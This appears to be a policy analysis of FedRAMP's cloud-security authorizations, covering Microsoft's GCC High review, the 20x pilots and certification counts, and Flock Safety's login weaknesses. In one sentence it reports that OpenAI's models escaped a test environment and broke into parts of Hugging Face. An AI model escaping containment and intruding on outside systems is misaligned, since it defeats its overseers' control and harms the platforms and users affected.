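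In October 2023 Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His team had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions over three and a half years. That is about twelve weeks' work for one person, so most of the delay came from waiting.

Microsoft disputes the reviewers' account. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise" and said something was always missing "because there was no standard" for the diagrams. The company says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share what FedRAMP wanted. FedRAMP eventually gave Microsoft a template, but only after the argument had begun.

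By then the Justice Department was using GCC High widely. At a meeting in December 2023, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side, and Bergin told FedRAMP that it should "essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the assessor. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring had no connection with the approval.

Waterman restarted the review with a new team within about a month of becoming director in 2024. The team set the diagrams aside and asked for evidence instead, but its leader complained of "getting stiff-armed" by Microsoft. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found "fundamental" problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never passed this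 on to the company.

FedRAMP approved the product anyway, because refusing would have affected the agencies that already used it. It imposed conditions and attached a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

Supporters of 20x can point to the years spent arguing over diagrams. If Bergin is right that there was no standard, the fix is a stated requirement and a pass-or-fail test. But Waterman's second team asked for evidence instead of diagrams and didn't get much further. 20x also lets a new company come to FedRAMP before it has any federal customers, when a refusal would disrupt nobody. That advantage doesn't apply to a large provider that agencies already depend on.

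Critics can answer that the official assessment and the Justice Department's review both passed GCC High, and that only FedRAMP's staff held it up. FedRAMP stopped doing that kind of second review three months after the approval. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain its systems, which the written security plan for GCC High had not mentioned. A check on whether files are encrypted would not have revealed this either. Microsoft says it told department officials before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

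The case is also a problem for critics who say too few people are checking. FedRAMP still had most of its staff in 2024, and its reviewers found serious problems, but the product was already too widely used to refuse, and more reviewers would not have changed that.

### Whether FedRAMP should judge security

Both arguments rest on a disagreement about FedRAMP's job. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 White House memo M-24-15, says FedRAMP's job is to protect the public when the government shares its data with cloud companies. Mill said that after a breach, the public "doesn't expect FedRAMP to say they're just a paper-pusher".

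The memo's wording is closer to Mill's view. It calls for "an expert program that can analyze and validate" what providers claim about their security, and it tells FedRAMP to "consistently assess and validate" their architectures and encryption schemes. FedRAMP could not do this for encryption when it reviewed GCC High.

But validating a claim is different from deciding whether a risk is acceptable. FedRAMP could confirm that a provider encrypts its backups and still leave each agency to decide whether the product is safe enough for its own data. The law already gives agencies that decision. GSA's position is compatible with the memo if "sufficient information" means information that somebody at FedRAMP has verified, but not if FedRAMP only confirms that a package is complete, which is how it described its Rev5 reviews from March 2025.

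FedRAMP does set some minimum security standards of its own, and its new vulnerability rules allow it to revoke a certification. In July 2026 Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). The remarks followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

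FedRAMP has also described 20x in terms that invite agencies to rely on it. Its page on Marketplace labels says that for 20x services, "the validation package always accurately reflects the service's current status". An agency could reasonably take this to mean that FedRAMP has checked the package.

FedRAMP argues that better data would make up for the shortage of reviewers by reducing how much they have to read. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, a sponsored interview from summer 2026, FedRAMP's chief of staff, Ryan Hoesing, used the example of multi-factor login. An assessor used to accept a screenshot showing that the setting was on. Under 20x, a provider would report what share of each day's logins used multi-factor login. An agency's software could read that figure and alert a person if it dropped. This would be an improvement, but the agency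 needs the software and somebody to respond to the alert.

Many agencies have been relying on one another instead. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in July 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and depended on other departments for both review and monitoring (FedRAMP). OMB wants agencies to do this more. Barbaccia promised companies in September 2025 that agencies would "accept the work you've already done", in line with the legal presumption that an existing assessment is adequate. But GSA says the agencies judge the risk. If an agency accepts a package without looking closely, and FedRAMP has checked only that it is complete, the only outsider who has tested the product is the assessor the provider paid.

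## What the Low and Moderate pilots and the first certifications showed

FedRAMP ran two pilots before it wrote the final 20x rules. The first was at the Low level and accepted any company, while the second was at the Moderate level and admitted only a selected group.

### Phase One: Low, open to all

In Phase One, which ran from April to September 2025, each participating company tried to automate the checks for every KSI and hired an independent assessor to examine its approach. It then sent the results to FedRAMP and did not need an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 complete packages arrived between 30 May and 18 August. FedRAMP said the Joint Authorization Board had handled fewer services in its last four years combined. The largest category was compliance software, which companies use to manage their own audits.

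In late July, FedRAMP gave the first four authorizations to Flock Safety, which runs licence-plate cameras for police; Meridian Knowledge Solutions, which sells training software; and two security-compliance companies, InfusionPoints and Vanta.

FedRAMP had reviewed about half of the packages before the government shutdown, though the published totals differ slightly. The recap lists 26 packages and 13 completed reviews, while FedRAMP reported 27 submissions and 13 authorizations at the end of September. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP signals acceleration of requirements for machine readable packages* gives 12 authorizations out of 26 submissions. The shutdown stopped FedRAMP's meetings with providers until mid-November, and it finished the remaining reviews alongside the second pilot.

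### Phase Two: Moderate, by selection

Phase Two ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. Companies now had to pitch their approach before FedRAMP would admit them. FedRAMP chose three for the first group, all of which had passed Phase One: Meridian, the data-streaming company Confluent, and Paramify, which makes compliance software (FedRAMP, 2025). It offered up to seven more places in January.

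FedRAMP counted 14 qualifying submissions in all. It authorized the first group on 6 March 2026 and six more services by 27 April.

The assessor's job also changed. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* asked assessors to confirm that a provider's information was accurate, made sense and was generally complete. For example, they had to find out whether an automated check would fail when the service did not meet the criteria. But FedRAMP told them not to recommend whether to authorize the service, because it would decide that itself.

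### Where 20x stood in November 2026

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification under the 2026 rules. Will reported it on 3 November, along with these totals:

| Type of 20x certification | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full Class C | 1 | Perplexity |
| Full Class B | 0 | |
| Class A | 7 | |
| Pilot Class C (Moderate) | About 14 | ChatGPT, Filevine |
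| Pilot Class B (Low) | 12 | Gemini for Government, Flock Safety |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. About 34 certifications is still very few compared with the "many thousands" of services that FedRAMP hopes to list. Companies earned most of the 34 in the pilots, under earlier and looser rules. According to FedRAMP, the Marketplace did not label them as pilot certifications until 21 October 2026.

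The next pilot is for Class D, the old High level, where a breach could lead to deaths. In September, FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposed taking at most ten companies, each with a full Class C certification by 1 December. Four weeks before that deadline, only Perplexity had that certification. FedRAMP has since postponed the pilot to January 2027 and promised new dates by mid-December, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026).

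### Speed

FedRAMP built 20x quickly for a government programme but missed most of its own target dates. The plans in this table come from posts FedRAMP published in August and September 2025.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Finish Phase One | October 2025 | About half of the reviews done by the end of September, the rest during Phase Two |
| Finish Phase Two | December 2025 | End of March 2026, with some authorizations later |
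| Open Low and Moderate to everyone | January 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Start a pilot for High (now Class D) | July to September 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |

The shutdown lasted about six weeks, so it explains only a small part of the seven-month delay in opening 20x to everyone. The delay also came from FedRAMP dropping its plan to open Low to all companies before starting on Moderate, which it did because most providers wanted Moderate. As a result, an ordinary company that missed the August 2025 deadline had no way into 20x for a year, apart from the few places in Phase Two. Its alternative was Rev5, which still required a sponsor.

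FedRAMP aims to decide on each package within 30 days, but the Phase One packages still unreviewed when the shutdown ended had been waiting at least 87 days. That is a poor result, though FedRAMP had not expected so many applicants and the shutdown accounts for half the wait.

The first full certification, Perplexity's, is more encouraging. Class C applications opened on 31 August and Perplexity was certified by 2 November, so the review took nine weeks at most and may have met the target. But Perplexity was an easy case because it already had a Low authorization from February. Nobody yet knows how long a newcomer will wait when many of the nearly 100 products in progress reach FedRAMP at about the same time.

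FedRAMP has clearly become faster at processing Rev5 authorizations, which made up 131 of the 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025. That December, Waterman told the FedRAMP Board that the office was processing Rev5 packages in under 30 days. The automated checks in 20x contributed little to that speed.

### Rigour

FedRAMP concluded from Phase One that KSIs could show a service's security "in near real time" and improve "confidence and overall security". The first claim is plausible because providers built working checks. FedRAMP has not published the comparison needed to support the second. It could, for instance, have assessed the same service under both Rev5 and 20x to see which assessment found more weaknesses.

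The quality of the packages varied widely. FedRAMP described the best as "extremely high quality" and the worst as "terribly confusing". It has not published how many it rejected. The 13 completed reviews match the 13 authorizations it reported, so it may have rejected none. It may also have kept weak packages open while their providers fixed them.

Assessors also had trouble. After Phase One, FedRAMP decided that independent assessment would have to "change entirely" from checking controls one by one against a minimum standard. Yet after Phase Two, it reported that assessors "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". This is a serious problem when providers write their own pass rules. If one assessor reads the code behind a check and another looks only at its output, their reports do not mean the same thing. FedRAMP listed code review by the assessor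 and clear failure criteria among the practices that sped up its own reviews, which suggests that some packages lacked them.

FedRAMP also relaxed its independence rules for Phase Two. An assessor could examine a company it had advised within the previous two years, and could use its own software in the assessment. FedRAMP wanted assessors and providers to work closely while they invented a method, and it still barred assessors from consulting for the provider during the pilot. But the exemption weakened a check that was already done by a firm the provider pays.

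For the prioritised AI services, FedRAMP offered to do the whole assessment itself, which it had never done before. This removes the payment problem, but it also means that no outside assessor checked these services, which FedRAMP both approves and promotes.

All the 20x services so far run on infrastructure that had already passed Rev5, the older process, so the pilots did not test 20x on the data centres underneath. They showed only that 20x works for software on an approved cloud, which is much easier to assess than the cloud itself. FedRAMP plans to use the Class D phase to write 20x rules for companies that run their own hardware.

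### Flock Safety and the login requirement

Flock Safety's case shows how hard it is for an outsider to check a 20x approval. More than 5,000 police departments reportedly use the company's cameras, and officers search the resulting records through a website. FedRAMP authorized the platform at Low on 25 July 2025, according to FedRAMP's Marketplace listing, *Flock Safety Platform*.

One Phase One KSI covered multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password to log in. FedRAMP told providers to enforce "phishing-resistant MFA" for "all user authentication". Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, do not rely on a code that a user could be tricked into typing on a fake website. FedRAMP's *2025.05 20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) required providers to apply every KSI to everything in the assessment scope.

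On 3 November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock. They wrote that Flock offered police customers multi-factor authentication (MFA) but did not require it, which the company had confirmed to Congress (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025). They added that Flock did not "natively support" phishing-resistant MFA and still allowed codes sent by text message. Congressional staff had found stolen passwords for at least 35 customer accounts. In Illinois, a federal drug agent had run searches with a local detective's login.

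According to Apostol's *Stolen Police Logins Raise Flock Safety Surveillance Camera Security Concerns*, Flock replied that MFA had been the default for new customers since November 2024 and that 97% of its police customers had turned it on. If Flock serves 5,000 departments, about 150 would still be without it. The 97% also includes customers using any kind of MFA, even text messages, so Flock's reply does not address the complaint about phishing.

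The two lawmakers did not mention FedRAMP, and their letter does not show that the authorized service failed the KSI. The authorization may not cover local police accounts, because FedRAMP's scope rules are about federal customers' data. Federal users might also sign in through their own agency's login system, which could supply phishing-resistant MFA even if Flock does not offer it "natively". FedRAMP required Phase One packages to include instructions for agencies on connecting such systems. Flock's assessor and FedRAMP may also have missed a gap or accepted one.

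The Marketplace listing gives the product's name and level but does not describe the scope, and it refers readers to Flock for the package. A police chief or journalist who sees "FedRAMP Certified" next to "Flock Safety Platform" could easily assume that the label covers every login.

A narrow scope could comply with the rules and still miss the risk in this case. The drug agent was a federal user but got in through a local account, so even a perfect check of federal accounts would have found nothing. An earlier letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office cited several cases, documented by activists and the press, in which local police shared Flock passwords with federal agents for immigration-related searches. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported on a Republican senator's inquiry into access to Flock's data, and Flock told Axios that it is improving its privacy features.

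### Reuse of commercial audits

In 2025 GSA also wanted companies to reuse their commercial security work under 20x, and a SOC 2 audit was the obvious candidate. But FedRAMP found that no Phase One participant was interested in reusing one, and it didn't explain why. Participants had to hire an assessor to test their KSIs anyway, so an existing audit would probably have saved them little.

FedRAMP nevertheless built Class A on SOC 2. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) explains that agencies were already relying on SOC 2 reports when they tried out products outside the FedRAMP process. Class A brings those trials into the shared system and gives a company a federal listing before it pays for a federal assessment.

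Commenters questioned the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP said it was aware of the concerns, but that Class A is temporary and meant for pilots where little could go wrong. Once a federal customer uses the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026). That is a sensible limit if agencies respect it, but FedRAMP only recommends extra safeguards when an agency wants to use a Class A product for something more sensitive.

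The audit also does not carry over to the higher classes. FedRAMP wrote that "no reciprocity is intended or will be granted", so a company that moves up to Class B or C must go through the full assessment. Reusing the audit lets a company start selling sooner, but the company must still pay for the later assessment, a cost the 2025 goal seemed meant to remove.

### Use by agencies

A FedRAMP approval is of little use unless agencies rely on it to issue their own ATOs. Waterman acknowledged in December 2025 that FedRAMP had spent nine months winning industry's trust and now had to "do the same for federal agencies". Most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and Waterman blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point.

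FedRAMP lacks the data to show how widely agencies use the pilot products, but older Marketplace listings give some indication. Before July 2026, they showed how many agencies had reused each approval. Copies from that period, including FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, show one authorization and no reuses each for Flock and Perplexity. Flock's one authorization is probably FedRAMP's own approval of the service rather than a sign of an agency customer, because FedRAMP's *General Services Administration* page includes Flock in a list of 28 authorizations under FedRAMP's name.

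On 17 July 2026, FedRAMP removed reuse counts from public view. ChatGPT's FedRAMP listing still shows one authorization, although OpenAI had offered the product to agencies for $1. That number is labeled as including reuse, but it may not since the July change. Low counts could also mean that agencies use the products without sending FedRAMP their ATO letters. FedRAMP was able to collect reuse data for the older Rev5 path, where it recorded 350 new reuse ATOs in fiscal year 2025.

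The evidence for Perplexity is somewhat firmer. The company says its new certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its products, as Will reported. But this is the company's own announcement, and it does not show how many people use the service or whether 20x made the agencies' reviews cheaper.

FedRAMP's *RFC-0034 Technical Advisory Group Changes* describes the underlying problem as government and industry each expecting the other to change first. The group of agency experts that was supposed to help had become "effectively inoperable", partly because so many technical staff had left government. FedRAMP proposed borrowing up to ten security specialists from agencies to work on 20x packages four days a week. It also wanted at least three agencies to issue ATOs during the Class D pilot. The earlier pilots had no such goal, so this would be the first direct test of whether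 agencies can make decisions from 20x evidence.
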